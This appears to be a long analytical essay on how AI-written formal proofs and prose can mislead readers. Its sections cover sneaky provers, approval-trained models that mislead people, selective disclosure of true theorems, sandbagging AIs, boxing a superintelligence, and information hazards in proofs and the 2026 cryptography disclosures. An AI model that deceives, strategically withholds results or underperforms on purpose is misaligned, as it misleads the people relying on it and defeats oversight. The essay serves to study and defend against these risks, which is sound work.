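Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The postcondition keeps both copies of 1 from the first list and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it rejects the correct result.

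Participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in their judgments of both. If one formal statement in ten is wrong and readers perform at this level, about 7% of the statements they accept will still be wrong, so their reading lowers the error rate by less than a third.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Language models had written the comments too, and Kaufman and Murali separated those that matched the postcondition exactly from those that added a condition, left one out, or did both. Compared with exact comments, the faulty ones multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.58. If accuracy were 65% with exact comments, it would fall to 52% with faulty ones. Faulty comments also made people more confident than no comment did, with average ratings of 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5.

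These effects might be larger or smaller for mathematicians reading Lean. The participants worked through ten unfamiliar functions in under an hour, whereas a specialist might spend a day on one important theorem. But in a follow-up study, ten people who thought aloud often compared the postcondition with the documentation clause by clause, which seems to be why they missed some errors. Someone who checks a Lean statement against its docstring would be using much the same method.

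### Explanations written to convince

Explanations of ordinary AI answers create a similar problem. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

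Nobody had trained those explanations to deceive, but in 2024 OpenAI researchers deliberately did something close to that in a study of *prover-verifier games*. A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

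As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions judged the helpful prover's more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The sneaky prover had trained only to fool a small model, but what it learned also worked on people. Training for legibility also limited gains in accuracy, with the helpful prover improving only about half as much as a model trained solely for correct answers.

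Later that year Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that language models can learn to mislead people even when nobody asks them to. They trained models in the usual way, on human approval, and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks.

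In mathematics, some developers replaced the trained verifier with a proof assistant. Koren describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. Prose has no effect on the kernel, so a prover can't earn this reward by writing persuasively, and the reward doesn't train it to explain the proof clearly or accurately. If a developer separately trains the explanation on readers' approval, Wen's result fully applies to it.

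### How far AI-written text moves opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published one in 2025 with almost 77,000 participants in Britain, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasiveness made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model added little. The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

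In election experiments from the same year, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Models that were not allowed to use facts and evidence persuaded people much less.

These figures don't transfer directly to mathematics, where readers can often check a claim and are rarely defending a political party. The finding about facts seems likely to matter more. A paper that comes with a Lean proof consists almost entirely of claims that look checkable, and few readers will check more than a handful of them.

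All of these experiments used models that people could still evaluate, given time, and the models in the political studies are now more than a year old. No one has measured how a system far better than people at both mathematics and writing could affect a reader. The sneaky prover gives some reason to expect larger effects, because people's accuracy kept falling as its training continued. The 2009 study is evidence against this, because readers who could check its short proofs gave the author's name no weight. The evidence supports the modest worry that unchecked text can make a competent reader skip a step or misjudge a lemma, but it doesn't support the claim, which some of Christiano's commenters took seriously, that a text could take control of its reader.

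### The label "formally verified"

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to the words "formally verified". The closest study is a survey by Weber and Czocher (2019), *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, which asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. They disagreed about one that relied on a computer. This result may not apply to formally verified proofs, because a proof assistant checks every step, while a computer-assisted argument leaves part of the work to a program that readers may have reason to doubt. Attitudes may also have changed a good deal since 2019.

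The uncertainty model suggests that the verification label could lead readers to trust a paper's prose because its theorem is true. A valid Lean certificate rightly removes nearly all doubt that the formal theorem follows from its axioms. Readers will still be uncertain about the paper's lemmas, its explanation of why the method works and the importance of the result. The certificate is little or no evidence on those questions, but it may make readers more confident about them, as a famous name did for Gowers's heuristic. This would matter for a document like the Navier–Stokes paper, whose written argument departs from its Lean proof in at least two places.

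Weber and colleagues report that 74% of the 118 mathematicians they surveyed sometimes read a published proof to understand it, without checking whether it is correct. These readers have already accepted the theorem and are learning from the text. A Lean certificate is a much better reason than a journal's approval to stop checking the theorem, so it may lead more people to read the explanation without checking it.

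There is also evidence against the spread of trust. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 203 mathematicians to rate a short geometric proof. Some learned that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a well-known collection of beautiful proofs. Pure mathematicians who saw the source rated the proof's beauty at 12.69 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 10.55 for those who did not. The source did not significantly affect ratings of the proof's precision or usefulness. Applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with the book, showed no effect even on beauty ratings.

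A label for beauty raised judgements of beauty and didn't change the others. If "formally verified" worked the same way, readers would trust the theorem but still read the prose critically. I doubt the comparison is quite fair, though.

The readers could judge the precision of a half-page proof for themselves, and precision is easy to tell apart from beauty. But "the theorem is verified" sounds almost the same as "the paper is verified", and news reports often confuse the two.

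An experiment could settle much of this. It could use the false factorisation from the previous section, because the theorem has a valid Lean proof and any mathematics student can find the errors in the written argument. One group would read the argument with no label, another would see "formally verified in Lean", and a third would see a label saying that Lean had checked the theorem but not the text. The experiment would measure the share of each group that found the errors. If half the unlabelled group found them and the bare label reduced this to 35%, about 170 readers per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The third group would show whether a more careful label, which would be easy to add, is enough to undo the harm.

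## Manipulation with true and verified statements

The false factorisation and the faulty comments in the studies above misled people because they were wrong. But an author can also mislead readers using only true statements, all of which a proof checker will accept. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition of the word, which philosophers still dispute.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them judge, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to define manipulation, none of which has won general agreement.

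*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes deception to mean intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and counts it as one kind of manipulation. Other kinds need no falsehood. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes.

Teaching also intentionally changes what people believe. A program that decides the order of a student's mathematics exercises would be useless if it had no effect on the student's beliefs. Some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would count the program as manipulative for doing what it is meant to do. The student can also ask for the influence, which the airline passenger did not. Teachers leave out a great deal, but a student who later learns what was missing can usually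 build on the earlier lesson, whereas the passenger who looks up the accident rate will probably feel cheated.

### Four accounts and three cases

Suppose an AI delivers verified results about the software in a hospital drug pump. Consider three things it might write.

- **A misleading name.** A lemma says that the controller always produces an output. The AI calls it `pump_never_fails`, although the output could be the wrong dose.
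- **A one-sided introduction.** It lists five good properties of the pump, each with a Lean proof, and omits a serious fault that the AI also found.
- **A frightening warning.** The AI proves that a certain sequence of button presses causes an overdose, and it rightly advises hospitals to stop using the pump. It opens with a dying patient because fear gets attention.

One popular idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Strictly, this means influence that involves no deliberation at all, as subliminal advertisements would if they worked. None of the three texts is like that. A looser version covers any influence that isn't rational. This includes the name and the warning, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does, which few people would call manipulative. It excludes the introduction, because everything in it is a good reason to buy the pump.

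The *trickery* account does better. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. The name produces a false belief, and the introduction draws attention away from the fault. The warning is acceptable as long as the fear fits the danger. If the fault would occur once in a billion uses, the example of the dying patient would be hard to defend. The account has trouble explaining why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative, since they trick nobody, but there is little room for nagging in a written proof.

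Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". On this view, adding an honest sentence such as "we report only the favourable results" would largely stop the introduction from being manipulative. The warning already isn't manipulative, since anyone can see that it is meant to alarm. Critics reply that guilt trips are obvious to their targets and still manipulative. Carroll and colleagues raise a further difficulty for AI systems, which is deciding what the person must be unaware of. It could be the system's training, its way of choosing words, or the fact that it is operating at all. Nobody fully understands how a large model chooses its words, so a standard that required people to understand this would make everything the model writes count as hidden influence.

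Recent work on AI often adds a *hidden objective* to the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. It cites work by Shen and colleagues, in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Under this definition, even the sound warning could be manipulative if, for instance, a developer had secretly trained the AI to promote a rival pump.

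| Account | Misleading name | One-sided introduction | Frightening warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason (loose) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | Only if the fear exceeds the danger |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if readers take it as a plain label | Yes, unless the author admits the selection | No |
| Hidden objective | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective |

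The last row is hard for a reader to judge, because the reader can see the text but not the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an *incentive* to influence people, which exists when doing so raises the system's reward in training, from an *intent*, which requires something like planning for the effect. A system can have the incentive without acting on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and a finished Lean file offers little evidence of either incentive or intent.

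An AI may be able to manipulate without intent. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, manipulation requires only negligence, meaning that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the target. This account fits a model trained on human approval fairly well, because text that people approve of earns the same reward whether it revealed good reasons or only sounded as if it did.

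Whoever wrote the pump files might argue that every lemma needs a name and every introduction has to leave something out. Noggle has a good answer to this. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train on the way to a job interview.

Anne Barnhill, another philosopher in the survey, argues that for many practical purposes people can ask which feature of an influence is objectionable without defining manipulation. Here, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or misdirecting someone's judgement. The trickery account gives the most convenient test for verified outputs, which is to ask what readers end up believing and whether the evidence supports it. This test requires no knowledge of the AI's aims.

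### Five true theorems about the wrong design

A company has to choose between two designs. Ten properties matter equally. Design A has six of them and design B has eight, but the company doesn't know this. It asks an AI for help and receives five theorems, each proving that A has one of the properties. There are no theorems about B. Lean accepts all five, and the company picks A.

There are 252 ways to choose five properties out of ten. If someone had drawn the five at random beforehand, all five would hold for A in 6 of the 252 cases (2.4%) and for B in 56 (22%), so passing such a test is good evidence of a strong design. But if the AI searched for five properties that hold, it would have found them for any design that has at least five. The theorems show only that A has at least five good properties.

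If the company began by thinking every total from zero to ten equally likely, it would expect five. Five passes in a random test should raise that estimate to about 9.3, but five hand-picked passes should raise it only to 7.5, the average of the totals from five to ten. The Lean files would be identical in both cases, because a proof doesn't record why someone chose to prove that theorem.

Even a company that made this correction could go wrong, because it would expect 7.5 good properties from A and still only five from B, about which it had heard nothing. Salesmen have long known how to exploit this. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, the economist Paul Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which a particular furnace has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. The chart may be accurate, but the customer would still want to know which furnaces it leaves out.

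The remedy is to require the AI to use a proof assistant to prove, for each property and each design, either that the property holds or that it fails. If twenty proofs are too many, the company can pick a few properties at random and require proofs only for those. It shouldn't let the AI choose either this sample or the original list of ten, since almost any design has many true points in its favour.

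Selection isn't always bad for readers, since they could never read everything an AI can prove. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, find that selective disclosure can benefit both the sender and the receiver, depending partly on how much senders compete and how wary receivers are. A second AI, rewarded for proving theorems in favour of B, might have saved the company from its mistake, provided the two systems didn't cooperate.

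### When suspicion forces the truth out

A suspicious enough buyer can sometimes defeat selective disclosure. In Milgrom's economic model (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981), buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year. The salesman in these models may keep quiet but cannot lie, and the same is true of an AI whose every statement must pass a proof checker.

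Suppose a single design has between zero and ten good properties, with each total equally likely, and an AI wants the design to look good. If readers took silence to mean the average of five, the AI would disclose any total of six or more. It would then stay silent only about totals from zero to five, which average 2.5, so it would disclose totals of three or more as well. Readers would lower their estimate again, and the argument repeats until only a design with no good properties gains nothing from disclosure. This process is called *unravelling*.

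The same suspicion helps the company choose between the two designs. If it knows that the AI favours A, it should assume that A has exactly five good properties, because the AI would have proved a sixth. It should also assume that B has all ten, because the AI would have exposed any failing. Both totals are wrong, but the company now correctly chooses B. The AI's best response is to prove A's sixth property and B's two failings, and the company then knows which properties each design has.

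For a reader to infer from an omission that the missing evidence goes against the AI's position, the AI must be unable to fake evidence, and disclosing it must take little effort. Proof checking meets the first condition, and a capable AI may come close to meeting the second. The reader must also know which way the AI is pushing and that it has the missing evidence. These two conditions are much harder to satisfy.

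The last condition fails when the reader doesn't know what the AI could have proved. Suppose a property has an even chance of holding and the AI wants people to think it holds. With probability q, the AI can settle the question. It publishes a proof if the answer is favourable and otherwise says nothing. After silence, the probability that the property holds is

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

Suppose an AI can prove the correct answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, whichever answer is correct, but reports only answers that favor its aim. If the reader initially considers both answers equally likely, the probability that the answer is favorable when the AI is silent is (1 − q)/(2 − q). If q is 1, this probability is zero, and the reader is right to assume the worst. It is 9% when q is 0.9, 33% when q is 0.5, and 47% when q is 0.1. In the last case, silence is hardly any evidence of an unfavorable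 answer, because the AI usually could not have proved either answer.

A reader is unlikely to know q for a system that proves theorems no person could. Past performance is some guide, but it goes out of date with each new model, and an AI that sometimes failed on purpose could make its later failures to answer seem genuine. Some statements also can't be proved or refuted from Lean's axioms. So a reader who demands a proof either way can prevent the AI from passing off silence as a favourable answer, but still can't tell whether the AI withheld the answer or didn't have one.

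### The honest prosecutor

Suspicion doesn't protect readers if the AI chooses the question and then reports the full answer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt and chooses how to investigate, but must by law report the full outcome.

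With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

The prosecutor tells no lies, and the judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. Yet the investigation does not make the verdicts more accurate. The judge gets 70 of the 100 right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without listening.

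Suppose the defendants are instead 100 designs, 30 of them safe, and an engineer adopts any design that is at least as likely to be safe as not. The AI proposes a formal definition of safety that all the safe designs and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones satisfy. The engineer understands the definition and knows these rates. The AI then gives valid proofs for all 60 designs that satisfy the definition. The engineer adopts them, and half are unsafe. The AI would lose this power if the engineer wrote the formal statement, as the earlier discussion of misleading statements recommended. A stricter engineer would also fare better. If adoption required 90% confidence, the AI's best definition would get about 33 designs adopted, about three of them unsafe.

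Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor can't conceal the result. A reader who doesn't know what else the AI tried has neither protection. Suppose the AI privately tries three such definitions on each design and delivers one that worked. If an unsafe design has an independent three-in-seven chance of satisfying each definition, about 57 of the 70 unsafe designs will pass at least one. The engineer, who thinks the AI tried only one definition, adopts 87 designs and still believes that half are safe, when only about a third are.

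### Could text alone overpower a careful reader?

The readers discussed so far reasoned well but lacked information. The comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* discuss the more drastic possibility that a superhuman AI could write something that overrides a reader's judgement.

The commenter who doubted that a printed page could "hack" people also suggested having volunteers read the text first, in case it could. The commenter reasoned that anyone it harmed would still have only ordinary human intelligence, so other people should be able to notice and contain the damage. The history of supposedly irresistible influence gives some support to the commenter's doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes popular beliefs about subliminal advertising and hypnosis as almost certainly wildly exaggerated, and it cites a large review in which Michael Phillips concluded that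 critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power.

A good counterargument was that the AI doesn't need hypnosis, only an appealing idea and a reader who reasons imperfectly. One commenter argued that people have already written books that take over lives, and "they call them bibles". Suppose the AI writes a textbook on building safe AI that contains a single gap, hidden by exceptionally persuasive hand-waving. Asked how sure a reader could be of finding the gap, one participant answered "Not confident at all" and added that the hard part was choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems.

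Another commenter thought the AI might appeal to people's desires rather than their reasoning, by offering excellent recipes, beautiful music or a way of getting rich that works. Someone suggested choosing guards who would be hard to sway, and the reply was that everyone can be swayed by something. Offering people what they want is closer to bribery than to manipulation as most philosophers define it, since a scheme that makes money is a real reason to keep listening.

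The two sides were partly discussing different claims. Religious texts are weak evidence that a page can control whoever reads it, since families and schools have usually reinforced them over centuries, and most people remain unconverted by most scriptures. They are much better evidence that text can change some people profoundly. A hostile author may need only that, since a text that won over one reader in a thousand would win over about ten in ten thousand. The experiments on political persuasion described earlier measured average shifts in opinion, which can conceal a few large changes.

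Proof checking weakens the argument about hand-waving, because the author can't hide a gap in the proof itself, only in the definitions, the axioms or the prose. A careful reader therefore knows where to look for it, unlike the reader of an ordinary textbook.

Others would limit the length of the output rather than rely on careful readers. In a later discussion of a plan for a cryptographic box, Lysandre Terrisse thought that 65,536 bits was too much output to accept from a superintelligence. As plain text, that is 8,192 characters, or about three pages. The figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement. A limit of that size would rule out the 199-page paper on the zeta function and most introductions to a subject, but it would not have helped the company with the two designs, because five short theorems about A fit on one page.

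## Harm from correct answers: information hazards

Readers can also cause harm, or come to harm, through a true fact they understand perfectly. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named this kind of risk an information hazard and defined it as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

A correct answer can cause harm even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Suppose an engineer asks an AI whether a certain lock can be opened without its key. The AI correctly answers yes and explains how, and the engineer leaves the printout on a train. Whoever finds it can burgle any house with that lock, even though the AI only answered the question and the engineer's beliefs are true and well supported.

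Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, which can be harmful without details because a capable person can work them out. For instance, once one country had exploded an atomic bomb, others knew that the effort could succeed. An *attention hazard* can come from drawing attention to facts that are already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most dangerous one spares them much of the search.

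A *signalling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is academics who avoid a topic because it attracts cranks. An AI company that publishes a very hard result also reveals how capable its unreleased models are.

Bostrom adds an *evocation hazard*, which comes from the wording. A vivid account can stir up feelings that a dry account of the same facts does not, and the dying patient in the drug-pump warning would be an example. Of the information hazards, this one is closest to manipulation. An editor could remove it by rewriting the text, but rewriting does much less to reduce the hazard from a pathogen's genetic sequence.

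### When the proof is the dangerous part

A verified answer is more useful to an attacker than a rumour, because the attacker knows it works. The proofs themselves also pose a problem, because many claims assert that something exists, and the simplest proof is to produce that object, called a *witness*.

The usual and most direct proof that a program has a security hole is an input that triggers it, and this proof is more dangerous when the claim is more serious. If the claim is only that the program can be made to crash, the input crashes it, but if the claim is that a stranger can run commands on the machine, the input is a working break-in.

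A harmless example shows that the witness is sometimes avoidable. The number 91 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Here is the direct proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem composite_91 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 91 :=
  ⟨7, 13, by decide⟩
```

The formal statement mentions neither factor, but the proof term contains both.

Another proof relies on a theorem of Fermat's. If n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. To test 91, we square repeatedly and keep only the remainders:

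2² → 4, 2⁴ → 16, 2⁸ → 74, 2¹⁶ → 16, 2³² → 74, 2⁶⁴ → 16

Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, 2⁹⁰ leaves the same remainder when divided by 91 as 16 × 16 × 74 × 4 does, which is 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so the calculation shows that 91 is composite without using its factors, 7 and 13.

How a proof shows that a number is composite matters for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains a very large number that everyone knows is composite. Fermat's test can confirm this in a fraction of a second without revealing the number's two prime factors, but a proof that displays the factors lets any reader work out the private key and decrypt the messages it protects.

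But a proof can leak the witness without stating it. In the list above, 2⁴ and 2¹⁶ both leave the remainder 16, so 91 divides 2¹² − 1, which equals 63 × 65. The factor 63 shares 7 with 91, and 65 shares 13. With a 600-digit number, such a repetition would almost never appear in so short a list, but a large quantum computer could find one, which is how Peter Shor's factoring algorithm works. Searching a proof for the digits of a secret is therefore a poor test of whether the proof reveals it.

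Sometimes a statement can be proved without giving readers any information they could misuse. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often of 256 bits. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so two different files must share one. This proof is harmless because it doesn't identify the files. A proof that gives an actual pair could let a fraudster get approval for one file and then substitute the other. Lean's kernel would accept either proof of the same formal statement.

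A proof can also contain a method. To show that someone can break a cipher in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a mathematician would normally describe a procedure and count its steps. A reader who follows the proof can then program the procedure, which in Lean may already be a definition that a computer can run.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Most encryption on the internet depends on factoring or on related problems about *elliptic curves*, curves whose points can be added together. *Post-quantum* cryptography uses different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by AI, on some lattice-based post-quantum schemes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government.

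A separate and more serious disclosure followed on 2 December, when the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That day the NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and eight large technology companies backed a faster transition. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

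The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, responded the next day. NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change.

Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest account on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

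The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help a rival estimate how much work the search takes. The companies also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Outsiders had nothing they could check, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, offered some confirmation. Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

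### What a claim without a method can do

Part of the response was what the agencies wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also sped up theirs, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

There was also a good deal of alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The title comes from a US official who also assured the public, "People don't need to hoard food." Some of the selling may have been rational, because bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve and many people soon suspected that these curves were the problem.

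That suspicion came largely from the warning itself. In the accompanying guidance, the NSA listed several encryption methods for removal. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the advice with the agency's usual recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Nobody in the government has confirmed his conclusion about the curves. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call the listed methods broken and that none of them is currently approved for US national security systems, so the NSA may have had an innocent reason for listing them. Even so, by 5 December Cook (2026) had described, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, rumours that had become more specific over a couple of weeks.

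A method that breaks a cryptographic curve can also be important without being an immediate threat. The best published attacks on a 256-bit curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. These figures are illustrative, since the real ones are secret.

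An announcement that a weakness exists tells an attacker something useful even if it gives no details. Suppose a foreign laboratory thought there was a 5% chance that a findable weakness existed, and a 40% chance of finding it within a year if it did. Its search would have had a 2% chance of success. A credible announcement that the weakness exists raises that chance to 40%. The laboratory has learned no mathematics, but a search that seemed hopeless now seems worthwhile. If it can also guess which algorithm to study, its chance of success rises further.

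### The argument over publication

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the secrecy forced the people responsible for security to rely on hints. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince later retreated from his strongest statements and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. An administrator with one RSA system and one elliptic-curve system would have got different advice from Prince and Valsorda about whether both were urgent.

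Soghoian mainly fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems down. He also says that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

Openness also lets outsiders correct exaggerated fears. After Anthropic published its lattice results, independent cryptographers judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that the attack would require quantum resources "of astronomical proportions". This example supports publication, but it is a favorable case. Anthropic published the results partly because they were not dangerous, and scrutiny of a practical attack would have been less reassuring.

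The main argument for withholding a practical attack is that replacing encryption takes years. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New software cannot protect those copies, so publishing an attack would do some harm even after everyone had migrated. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a government that withholds a method can still release it later.

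A secret may not last long, however. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October. If Anthropic had made its discovery by then, and if the estimate holds for this kind of work, a Chinese laboratory could find the weakness by about January 2027. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may not have finished migrating by that date. Theft is also possible, and it worried intelligence officials, according to an Axios article that interstice reposted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

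Secrecy can also make a subject more attractive. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publication while others fix the affected systems, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the same article in their joint statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The next day Reuters reported that both companies, along with Google, had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's authority to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian replied that because "there is no way to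 maintain a monopoly over math", foreign companies would continue the work.

The best compromise is probably to name the affected algorithms and withhold the method. Confirmation would help attackers somewhat, but those capable of using it have surely read Valsorda. Administrators would gain more, because they could repair the right systems first and justify the expense to their employers. This compromise would not satisfy anyone who wants to check the claim. A zero-knowledge proof might satisfy them, and Google has already tried one for quantum circuits it kept hidden.

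### What happens when the comments go

Removing comments and neutralising names would do almost nothing to reduce these hazards. If we rename `composite_91` to `t1`, the numbers 7 and 13 stay in the proof term because the kernel needs them. An input that lets an attacker break into a computer works equally well without a description. If the danger is a method inside a long proof, deleting the explanation might slow a human reader, but a language model could write a new one from the formal proof. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld far more than comments in December, and their announcement still gave other laboratories a reason to search.

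Deleting comments can even make matters worse. If the number being factored were somebody's RSA key, a comment might warn the reader not to share the file. Lean would still accept the proof without the warning, and the next person to open the file might post it online as an example of factorisation.

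## Removing everything the machine did not check

An AI could sway readers through comments, which the checker does not examine. Deleting the comments before anyone reads them prevents this, but does little to keep a dangerous fact from readers. Nobody appears to have built a complete tool for stripping proofs in this way, although programmers have written most of the parts for other purposes.

### The procedure

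In the first section, an author named a theorem about the order of addition `dosing_order_is_safe` and added a docstring about patients and a comment about specialists. Stripping that file would take six steps.

1. Before the AI starts, a person writes the formal statement and every definition it uses, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Here that is `theorem t1 : ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a := sorry`.
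2. A computer compiles the AI's file in isolation and keeps only the proof terms. The comment about specialists disappears, which leaves `fun sedative painkiller => Nat.add_comm sedative painkiller`.
3. The computer discards docstrings and anything else that Lean stored beside the proof, including the sentence about patients.
4. It replaces every name the AI chose, so the proof becomes `fun x1 x2 => Nat.add_comm x1 x2`. The name `Nat.add_comm` stays because it belongs to Lean's library.
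5. It puts lemmas that don't depend on one another into a fixed order. This file has only one theorem, so nothing changes.
6. It attaches the proof to the person's statement, and the kernel checks the result.

The reader receives this:

```lean
theorem t1 : ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a :=
  fun x1 x2 => Nat.add_comm x1 x2
```

Stripping the plainly named version of the theorem produces exactly the same text. Comparing outputs in this way is a good general test of a stripping program, since two files that differ only in comments, names and order should give identical results.

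Writing the statement first also stops the AI from changing what the symbols mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that makes Lean interpret + as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's standard commands reported nothing wrong and displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

The ordering step needs some care because neutral names such as `lemma1` and `lemma2` depend on the order. One workable rule is to start with the lemmas that use no other lemma in the file, sort them alphabetically by formal statement and number them. The program then does the same for the lemmas that use only numbered ones, and so on. If two lemmas have the same statement, it keeps one.

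A proof term can also contain prose, because Lean allows text as a value:

```lean
theorem t1 : ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a :=
  let _ := "Several specialists have confirmed this."
  fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b
```

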